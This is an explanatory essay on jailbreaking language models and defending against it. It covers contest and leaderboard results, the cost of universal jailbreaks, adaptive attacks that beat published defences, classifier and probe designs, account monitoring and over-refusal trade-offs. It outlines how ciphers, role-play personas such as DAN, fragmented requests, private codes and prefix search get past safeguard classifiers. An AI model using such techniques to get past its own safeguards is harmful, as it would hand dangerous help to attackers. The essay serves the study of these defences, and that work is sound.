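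Contest averages are also a poor guide to progress over time. In a spring 2025 contest, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4 per cent. The drop to 2.8 per cent is hard to interpret because the earlier contest used 22 other models and concentrated on harmful actions by AI agents, and because attackers had about 19 more months to practise by the later contest.

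### The cost of a universal jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The researchers assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These techniques included role-play, false claims of authority, encodings and follow-up messages. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced attacker chose another 500 combinations.

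The researchers tested these attacks in June and July 2026 on the flagship models of four companies. They used 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whatever the user's purpose, and the other half made a harmful purpose obvious.

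Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers eliminated weak attacks early. They first tried each attack on eight requests per subject and kept it for that subject if it succeeded on at least four. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and again kept those that succeeded on at least half. Finally, they tried the attacks that were left on all 72 requests in the subject, and called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of them. The table counts attacks that were universal in at least one subject.

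| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The two searches used the same techniques, so the difference in their results shows how much skill matters. About 6 per cent of the random attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 77 per cent of the expert's. For Gemini, the share rose from 2 to 46 per cent. All four models refused nearly all of the chemical and explosives requests when the researchers asked plainly, so a tester who measured only those refusals would have missed most of the difference between the models.

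The average cost is the amount the researchers spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. A real attacker needs only one, and variations on one trick are worth less to him than different tricks. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests and fully tests only the promising combinations. In the subjects where the random search had found anything, this attacker would pay between $102 and $206 for Grok and between $307 and $581 for Gemini. The press release's claim that Gemini breaks "for under $300" therefore holds only under the first method. An attacker who skipped the eight-request check would pay up to $6,200 for Gemini. Grok was the cheapest model to break under every method.

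The $14,200 for the other two models is the least an attacker should expect to spend using the method of Timm and colleagues, who found no jailbreak for either model. They reasoned that if 3 in every 1,000 random attacks were universal, a search of 1,000 would find none only about 5 per cent of the time, so after a search that finds none, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is lower than that. A different method might cost less, or might find a jailbreak where theirs never would.

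FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result. It says $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every subject, but the full results include no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on that model, from either the random or the expert search. The expert had found ten on the previous version, Grok 4.3, so SpaceXAI seems to have strengthened the defenses in that area while leaving those in the others about as weak as before, or weaker.

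The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. A language model judged whether each answer complied, was relevant and contained enough harmful detail. When people checked 600 answers, they found that this judge had missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes and counted 2.3 per cent of the failures as successes. At those rates, an attack that worked on 90 per cent of requests would be recorded as working on about 69 per cent, below the threshold. These errors are unlikely to explain the zeros, because people who checked 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models found no successes.

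A more serious limitation is that the attacks were fixed in advance. Some included a prepared follow-up message, but none changed in response to what the model wrote. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, though they acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models. The zeros therefore show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted combinations of well-known techniques, but not how they would do against someone who studied their refusals and adjusted. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

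All four companies have since released newer models. Rankings can change quickly, so a company's position in July 2026 is a poor guide to how its next model will do. In August, F5 (2026), which sells security products, also ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in its index, but F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* later listed the newer Grok 4.7 High in third place. F5's tests differ from FAR.AI's, so this doesn't show that Grok's universal jailbreaks are gone.

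### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after GPT-5's release in August 2025, the institute's Xander Davies reported that this time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months for some models. It also depended on the subject, as experts needed 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes to get other harmful content.

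The institute had still broken every system it tested. Open-weight models were about 15 times as easy to break as closed ones. A model's general ability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well it resisted. This supports Davies' conclusion that the gains came from engineering work on safeguards rather than from more intelligent models.

By the summer of 2026, the best-defended models seem to have become harder to break quickly. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview about the leaderboard, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave estimated that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. His team had never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model. Gleave had argued for a decade that attackers would keep the advantage, but he now thinks defenders can prevent models from giving detailed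 help with plainly harmful requests. He is less hopeful about requests that have both good and bad uses.

The figures of 10 minutes, 7 hours and weeks come from different testers and don't form a single series, though they suggest rapid improvement. Expert time also depends on the expert, who may already know a trick that worked on the previous model. It measures how long it takes to find a jailbreak, not to use one. If an expert spends three weeks on an attack and then publishes it, the next person can use it with only a few minutes' work, until the company blocks it.

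### Counting refusals of harmless requests

All these measures would give a perfect score to a chatbot that refused everything. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a safety index on 1 December that is designed to avoid this. The index, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals.

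Suppose a score counted refusals of harmful requests twice as much as answers to harmless ones. A model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100, while one that refused 95 per cent of harmful requests and answered 90 per cent of harmless ones would score 93. The second model is more useful, but it also complies with one harmful request in 20. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the requests are for.

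The index combines four public tests with a new one that applies common jailbreak techniques. It covers only requests for help with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and child abuse. This makes refusals easier to score, because nobody has to decide whether a request deserved an answer. But it leaves out the ambiguous cases in which a false story is most likely to work. The index also averages results from a fixed set of tests, so it can't measure what a skilled attacker could achieve.

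Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their makers' services and runs open-weight models on its own computers without safety classifiers. Cisco left the filters off commercial models too. Both choices are defensible. An attacker can leave the classifiers out when running an open-weight model, but can't switch off the ones on OpenAI's servers. However, the same model could do well in one company's test and badly in the other's because the tests measure different things.

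### How much ability survives a jailbreak

A jailbreak can make a model worse at the task, a loss of ability that researchers call the jailbreak tax. A model that has to read a cipher, stay in character and write in an unusual format may also have trouble answering a chemistry question. If the tax were large, a successful jailbreak would matter less than the success rates suggest. Some earlier research found that it was large. The Cognitive Revolution cites an ETH Zurich study in which jailbreaking a model trained to refuse mathematics questions reduced its accuracy by up to 92 per cent.

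*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much capability five of Anthropic's models lose when they are jailbroken. The researchers tried 28 jailbreaks, most of them from people who had attacked Anthropic's deployed safeguards. They used the jailbreaks to ask every question on five multiple-choice science tests, most of them about biology, and scored the answers. To avoid underestimating an attacker, they asked in ten different ways and kept the best result for each jailbreak and test.

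When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its normal score. At that rate, a model that usually got 60 per cent of questions right would get about 40 per cent. Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, lost only 7.7 per cent when allowed as much reasoning as possible. Even when jailbroken, it scored higher on every test than Sonnet 4.5 normally did.

Much of the difference came from ciphers, which 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used. Opus 4.5 could read some that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. This supports the warning in *Jailbreak-Tuning* about encoded attacks, and means more capable models have largely lost the accidental protection GPT-3.5 had against Base64.

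The jailbreaks lowered performance more on questions that required reasoning. Across all the models, they reduced scores by 21.8 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but by 12.0 per cent on a test of biological knowledge that needed almost no reasoning. Zhu and colleagues regard this pattern as suggestive because it rests on only five tests. In a preliminary experiment in which the model acted as an agent, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40 per cent, even on a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training. A jailbroken model may therefore be only slightly worse at supplying a fact but much worse at carrying out a long operation.

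Boundary Point Jailbreaking, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, was the strongest attack in the study. It leaves the user's question unchanged and automatically searches for text to put in front of it, so that safeguard classifiers, separate models that block harmful exchanges, let the request through. In a test with 25 harmful biology prompts, it got past Anthropic's classifiers 92 to 100 per cent of the time on the three protected models, which lost less than 5 per cent of their ability. An elaborate cipher got through 52 to 92 per cent of the time, but the models lost about a third of their ability.

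This is a good example of an attack that FAR.AI's fixed combinations leave out, though it takes more work to set up and the models were older than Claude Fable 5. Correct answers to exam questions are also only a stand-in for help with a weapon, which involves practical work that no multiple-choice test covers. Zhu and colleagues conclude only that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making their best models less capable. They work for Anthropic, and the opposite conclusion would have made their company's products look safer.

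### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US government restricted it soon after because of a jailbreak involving cybersecurity. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the restrictions, and the model returned worldwide on 1 July, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*.

Published accounts differ on how serious the jailbreak was. AI Safety Newsletter treats it as a real fault that Anthropic had since addressed. AI Frontiers calls it an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak", but also argues that limited jailbreaks in high-risk subjects are dangerous. One of its authors had worked on the tests that found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two other companies' models.

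"Narrow" describes how many tasks a jailbreak works on, but a jailbreak's severity also depends on what those tasks are and whether other tools can already do them. A jailbreak that only helped attackers break into hospital networks could be serious if no available tool worked as well, and even one that worked for dozens of tasks might matter little if free software already did them all. Judging the government's decision would require knowing what the jailbroken model did and what an attacker could have done without it.

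The episode also shows that a model can do very well on one measure and fail on another. FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 two weeks after its return and found no universal jailbreak. But the test required a jailbreak to succeed on three-quarters of the requests in a subject, so a narrow one wouldn't have counted. The model could therefore have passed in June as well, even with the jailbreak.

When Claude Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of the cyber harms its classifiers were and weren't designed to prevent. Such a list can settle some disputes about whether safeguards failed, since giving help that the company never meant to block isn't a failure. People can still disagree about whether the company chose the right things to block, which is difficult to judge in cybersecurity because the same explanation of a software flaw can help one person repair it and another exploit it.

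### A common scale for severity

Anthropic also proposed a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which rates jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the rating adds up four scores: how much the jailbreak offers beyond public tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a practical attack, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic had an interest in such a scale because one of its products had just been restricted over a jailbreak that some called narrow, but other companies needed one too. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that when his team reports a jailbreak it considers severe, one developer may treat it as an emergency and another may say it doesn't plan to fix it.

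In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft scheme for the whole industry. According to Kumari in *Explained*, it is meant to give developers a common way to measure attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards. It doesn't cover other subjects, such as biological weapons. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scheme before then.

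Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four ratings, each from 0 to 3, that closely resemble Anthropic's. Capability gain and capability scope measure how severe a jailbreak is. Ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely someone is to use it. Adding the severity and likelihood scores gives a final rating from low to critical.

Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the result. It is 0 if the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, and 3 if the model becomes about as useful for cyberattacks as it would be with no safeguards. For example, a jailbreak might get a model to flood a website with traffic until the site stops working. Criminals already sell that service, so the jailbreak would help an attacker little, however easy it was to use. Scope is 0 if the method works for one specific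 action or target and can't be adapted, and 3 if it works without redesign for at least two entirely unrelated kinds of cyberattack.

The scheme would split the dispute over Claude Fable 5 into questions that people could answer separately. If the jailbreak was as narrow as AI Frontiers suggests, it would score low on scope, but that score wouldn't measure how much it helped an attacker. FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks would probably score high on ease of discovery, since a program found them by combining public techniques at random. Their capability gain is harder to judge, because Timm and colleagues checked whether the answers were detailed and relevant but not whether they were accurate.

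A jailbreak's rating also depends on what else is available to attackers at the time. As tools and models improve, a jailbreak that offers an advantage in 2026 may offer none in 2028, and its score would fall even if nobody fixed it. Similarly, if an attacker can get equivalent help from another company's poorly protected model for $58, jailbreaking a well-protected one adds little to what he can already do. The Forum warns that a jailbreak with a score of 0 can still be harmful, and says developers should still deal with it through their ordinary security procedures.

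## Defences beyond politeness training

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two of the models it tested in July 2026, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attributes this to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. Some layers involve further training of the model. Others are separate from it, such as programs that read each conversation or staff who suspend accounts. The layers address different weaknesses, and all have drawbacks, usually extra computing or refusals of harmless requests.

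### Claimed results and adaptive attackers

A new defence often looks strong in the paper that proposes it because its inventors tested it on a fixed set of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

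In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed some text, sent it to the defended model, scored the result and used the score to write better text. One version used the scores to train a language model to attack better, and in another a language model kept varying the texts that had worked best so far. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
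|---|---|---|
| Extra wording around the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | over 95% against all three |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96 to 100% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | over 90% against the first three, 71% against PIGuard |
| Hidden check unknown to the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | every case for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% once the attacker knew how it worked |

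MetaSecAlign, for example, had a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent on a standard set of attacks, but the adaptive search raised it to 96 per cent. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time.

These results don't measure how hard the defences were to beat. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power and let the search use the detectors' confidence scores, which a chatbot's users normally can't see. Also, most of the 12 defences were designed to stop prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, and Anthropic's classifiers were not among them. But the results are a strong reason to discount any defence that has only been tested against old attacks.

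### Training on known attacks

The most direct way to address mismatched generalization is to include examples of known jailbreaks, paired with refusals, in the safety training. This requires no extra computation per answer, but the developer has to repeat it for every new model.

Training against fixed personas seems to have worked very well against the famous jailbreak prompts of 2023. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested three persona prompts (DAN, AIM and "developer mode") on 100 harmful requests, with five attempts per request. The prompts succeeded on 95 to 100 per cent of the requests with Vicuna, an open model from 2023, but on no more than 1 per cent with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Plain requests succeeded more often with those two models, on 7 and 5 per cent respectively. Luo and Han think the likely reason is training against fixed personas.

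The same models were much weaker against disguised requests. With 36 attempts at each request, the most effective disguise succeeded on 98 per cent of requests with GPT-4o and 60 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Plain requests, given the same number of attempts, succeeded on only 8 and 6 per cent. Both models are now old, and Luo and Han switched off reasoning in the models they tested, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots. The gap between the two kinds of attack is what one would expect if developers had trained against the prompts they knew.

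Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, compare this with the arms race in ordinary computer security, where a defender patches one attack and leaves similar ones open. They argue that the race favours the attacker because a new jailbreak takes much less work than a new defence. Nasr and colleagues are less pessimistic about training itself. Research on image recognition found that training on a fixed set of attacks fails against new ones, but that searching for new attacks during training gives some protection, at least against the kinds of attack the search covers.

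Developers report large gains from newer training. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every other response was a failure, the failure rate fell by about four-fifths. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 cooperates with misuse less than any other model it has tested. Both results come from the companies' own tests. Gray Swan's tests of a later Astra model also showed low failure rates, but they covered chemical and biological weapons, so they don't confirm the cyber figure.

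### Teaching a model whose instructions count

A model receives operators' instructions and users' messages as one sequence of tokens, and training it to prioritise the operators' instructions is meant to stop users from overriding them. Williams-King and colleagues compare the weakness to a flaw in older programming languages such as C, which let attackers pass off data as instructions. Decades of attempts to patch that flaw had little success. The lasting remedy was to use languages that don't allow it, and nobody has yet built the equivalent for language models.

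Developers use training to defend against manipulation. OpenAI's method, from 2024, is called the instruction hierarchy. It uses examples in which a user's message or a web page contradicts the operator's instructions, and trains the model to follow the operator. The training also needs examples in which the two are compatible, or the model would start ignoring harmless requests. Before this, according to Williams-King and colleagues, telling OpenAI's models to ignore their previous instructions worked for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. They add that jailbreaks continued to exploit the same confusion about which instructions to follow.

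StruQ and MetaSecAlign, two of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, use related training to make a model treat outside text as material to work on, never as commands. Most of the attacks that beat them imitated messages from the system. This suggests that the models had learned to recognise authority partly by the wording of a message, which an attacker can copy. Ranking instructions also does little against a jailbreak that doesn't conflict with any other instruction, as the attack on gpt-oss-20b showed.

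The training can also make a model too rigid. For example, it may ignore an attached list of chores that the user has asked it to do.

### Reasoning about a written policy

Millière objected that preference training gives a model habits, which a clever prompt can bring into conflict. Training a model to think about its rules before it answers is meant to replace those habits with judgement.

To train its o1 model, OpenAI first gave a model the relevant safety policy and had it write out its reasoning as it answered requests. A second model picked the answers that applied the policy well. OpenAI then trained o1 on those examples with the policy text removed, so that it had to recall the rules and work out how they applied. A further round of training rewarded answers that a judge model with access to the policy rated as correct.

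o1 improved on earlier models but was still far from robust. The method also requires extra computing and makes the user wait longer for each answer, because the model has to write its reasoning first.

Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey jailbreaks and describe attacks that weaken refusals by leading the model through long, harmless reasoning. A model that reasons carefully can also reach the wrong conclusion from a false premise, such as the one the spies gave Claude.

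### Constitutional Classifiers

Safeguard classifiers can check a chatbot's input, its output, or both. Because a classifier is trained for a single task and not to please users, it avoids much of the conflict between helping and refusing. It can also stop an answer partway through, which shallow safety tuning rarely does.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built a pair of classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic started with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what is and isn't allowed. For example, it allows explanations of school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.

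The researchers then created more examples by translating the existing ones, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a language model generate new attacks, and added harmless requests so that the classifiers would learn not to block them. Because the examples are generated from the list, Anthropic can cover a new danger by adding a line to the list and generating more examples.

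One classifier checks the user's input. A second monitors the answer as the chatbot writes it and, after every token, estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Anthropic then offered people up to $15,000 to find a single method of getting a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions in detail. Over two months, 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours trying, according to Sharma and colleagues, who give an uncertainty range of about 3,200 to 7,400 hours. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

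The prototype was unusable, however, because it would have refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude's website. The researchers therefore built a more lenient version that needed less computing power and was aimed at chemical weapons, and tested it on computer-generated jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, 86 per cent of these succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, a difference of about 19 conversations that could have been due to chance. Running the classifiers increased the computing power required by 23.7 per cent.

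Of these two systems, the one that withstood thousands of hours of attack also refused nearly half of all requests, and the practical one had been tested only by a program. Some summaries mistakenly combine the best numbers from both.

In February 2025, a public demonstration let people try to break a version of the classifiers that covered chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Nobody got past the classifiers on all eight in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a method that Anthropic accepted as universal. The participants had help that a real attacker would lack, since an automated grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough. Even so, they broke the classifiers with roughly the same amount of effort that had failed against the prototype.

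### The classifiers of 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses in the older design, which arose because it checked the input and output separately. Attackers could scatter fragments of a request through a long harmless text and have the chatbot put them together. They could also get the chatbot to answer in a private code, so that the answer looked innocent to anyone who hadn't seen the question. Two attacks that combined these tricks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 32 per cent in one case and 49 per cent in the other. The gap between the two results suggested that attackers could find a method that reduced accuracy less.

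The researchers' solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It needed 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers, so they put a less demanding classifier in front of it. This first classifier can raise many false alarms because it only passes suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier and doesn't block them itself.

The savings are simple to work out. In their first arrangement, the front classifier cost about a third as much as the main one and passed on about 10 per cent of exchanges, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10, or 43 per cent of the cost of running the main classifier on everything. Their final arrangement replaced the front classifier with a linear probe, which uses the activations that the chatbot produces anyway:

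$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)$$

Here $a_t$ is the list of activations at token t, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers estimate that, for a mid-sized open model, a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion. The probe forwarded 5.5 per cent of exchanges, so the total fell from 43 per cent to about 5.5 per cent.

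Training such a probe is hard because each training example has one label for a whole exchange, but a harmful answer often begins harmlessly. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that opening as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the tokens it scored as most likely to be harmful, so that it could give a harmless opening a low score and still raise the alarm later. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't stop an answer.

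The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output pair | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
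| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost figures cover only the classifiers. If the old pair added about 24 per cent to the cost of running the chatbot, as the 2025 version did, the final system adds less than 1 per cent, which removes the main commercial excuse for running a chatbot without classifiers.

The gain in robustness is less certain. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the old pair's rate, they would have found 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in the same number of attempts. If such discoveries happen at random, testers would still find one or none about 12 per cent of the time at that rate. The final system is therefore probably more robust than the old pair, but these results don't show how it compares with the two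 systems in between.

The refusal rate also calls for caution. The paper compares its rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 points from 2025, but its own table gives 0.073 per cent for the old pair on real traffic. The improvement over that figure is much smaller.

Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the paid programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system. Boundary Point Jailbreaking later got past classifiers that Anthropic had deployed.

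These classifiers are also limited in subject matter. They look for help with weapons of mass destruction, and others look for cyberattacks. Neither kind would stop Bing Chat's declarations of love or a chatbot's offer to sell a car for one dollar. Mia and colleagues add that when a chatbot can also plan, remember and use tools, a filter may block the final answer only after the harm has begun. In their tests, low attack success rates for final answers could hide unsafe steps along the way.

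### Combining layers

Two defences that each miss 10 per cent of attacks will together miss 1 per cent if their mistakes are unrelated, and up to 10 per cent if their mistakes overlap. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with those of a separate classifier than two such classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the scores of the probe and the classifier worked better than averaging those of the two classifiers, although the probe needed far less compute.

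Luo and Han tested 15 defences and reached a similar conclusion. No single defence was best against every attack, but well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection while leaving ordinary answers nearly as good. They tested only single messages and existing attacks, so the combinations were not tested against the kind of attacker that Nasr and colleagues considered. Nasr and colleagues did try stacking several detectors, and they were still able to get past them.

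### Watching and suspending accounts

An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts leaves a pattern across conversations that no single one shows, and companies can search for it afterwards. OpenAI lists such searches among GPT-6 Astra's layers of defence, alongside refusals and classifiers. It is also stricter with accounts it considers risky, and says it has trained the model to respond differently to users flagged as high risk. According to *Our commitment to community safety*, The AI Brief's summary of an OpenAI post, penalties may include closing an account, banning the same person's other accounts and trying to stop them from opening new ones.

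Suppose a company detects only 5 per cent of an attacker's attempts. The chance that it misses all of 100 attempts is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. An ordinary user whose messages set off a false alarm 0.05 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of at least one alarm in 100 messages, but only about one chance in 50,000 of three or more. A company that acts only after a user's third alarm should catch most attackers and affect very few ordinary users.

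Unfortunately, in practice, alarms cluster around particular users. A chemist who sets one off will probably set off more, because she keeps asking about chemistry. Attackers can also spread their attempts over many accounts, and suspending an account can come too late, as it did for some of the targets in the espionage case.

There is little independent evidence on this layer. Jailbreak contests generally leave it out because they need the attackers to keep going. Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy, since the company searches their conversations for signs of wrongdoing, and refusal rates don't measure that loss.

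### The price of strictness

A classifier gives each exchange a score, and someone has to set the threshold above which an exchange is blocked. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. The 2025 prototype's 44 per cent refusal rate is an extreme case.

If real attacks are rare, most of a classifier's refusals are mistakes, even if it refuses very few requests. A classifier that refuses 0.05 per cent of requests refuses 50 in every 100,000. If only one of those 100,000 requests is dangerous, at least 49 of the 50 refusals are wrong. Whether that many mistakes are acceptable depends on how much harm the dangerous request could do.

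Refusals of harmless requests aren't spread evenly across topics, though. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised refusals more noticeably for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe blocked harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. An average over all traffic hides this because most traffic has nothing to do with science. Researchers therefore also use collections of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, to test how well a system tells harmless requests from harmful ones. They use samples of ordinary traffic to measure how often users are wrongly refused.

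Recent system cards, the reports companies publish with new models, give examples from cybersecurity. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in tests of cyber-related coding, but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than its predecessor at most cyber tasks with its safeguards off. With them on, as they are for ordinary customers, the two models were about equal, so honest users missed out on the improvement along with malicious ones.

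A developer can reduce over-refusal by allowing more kinds of request. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, a newsletter review of the model's system card, reports that Anthropic began to let everyone use the model to search source code for vulnerabilities, which programmers do to fix their own work. Anthropic continued to block the same search in compiled programs, where it is more often a step towards an attack. Anthropic says the new classifiers trigger 85 per cent less often. Much of that drop presumably comes from the change of policy, so the figure isn't evidence that the classifiers have become better at telling good requests from bad.

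The other defence is to check who is asking. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version does defensive work such as reviewing code, while OpenAI blocks more advanced tasks and plans to open them to trusted users in a programme called Daybreak. Unlike the chatbot, the company can verify that someone is a security tester. The scheme's fairness depends on the vetting, which may exclude a capable amateur who has no employer to vouch for him.

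### Whether a defence has to be perfect

Nasr and colleagues hold defences to the standard of computer security, where a system is not secure if an attacker can break it with a day of computing on rented processors. Most locks would fail an equivalent test, yet people still buy them. The reply to this standard is that a defence is adequate if attacks become slow and expensive and attackers are likely to get caught.

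Sharma and colleagues support this reply with a calculation, which they offer only as an illustration. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice may need correct help with each. If a jailbreak gets a detailed answer 60 per cent of the time, the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.6 per cent. The calculation assumes that the steps are equally hard and independent, and it leaves out that an attacker can ask again. But asking again produces several different answers, and a novice can't easily tell which one is right. Each further question also gives the company another chance to notice.

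The argument is weaker when a single answer is enough to cause harm, as a cruel reply to a suicidal user is and a working piece of malicious code might be. The argument also depends on how quickly a company responds, since other attackers can reuse a published jailbreak with little effort until the company blocks it. Anthropic can retrain its classifiers by editing the constitution, but it left them unchanged during the 2025 demonstration, so the test was harsher than real life in this respect.

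The reply seems right for the dangers that classifiers cover, provided the company monitors for failures and fixes them. Williams-King and colleagues, who are pessimistic about patching, make the same demand when they say that defenders must change how many resources attackers and defenders each need.

### Models that run without outer defences

None of this helps much with open-weight models. Someone who runs a model on his own computer doesn't have to run a classifier beside it, and there is no account to suspend. The only defence left is the model's training, and he can undo much of that by removing the refusal direction or by training the model on a hundred harmful examples.

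A developer could leave dangerous material out of pretraining, so that a jailbreak has less to extract. This is the only measure that stays in place wherever the model is run. However, a user can still paste the missing material into the prompt or train the model on it. Millière's objection that a model may need such knowledge to recognise a harmful request also applies.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several, so the security of the whole field depends heavily on its weakest capable models. Some people conclude that guarding the closed models is pointless, which is true only for help that the weaker models can also give. For anything that only the best closed models can do, the defences matter until an open model catches up. If that takes a year, good classifiers give vaccine makers and software companies a year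 to prepare.
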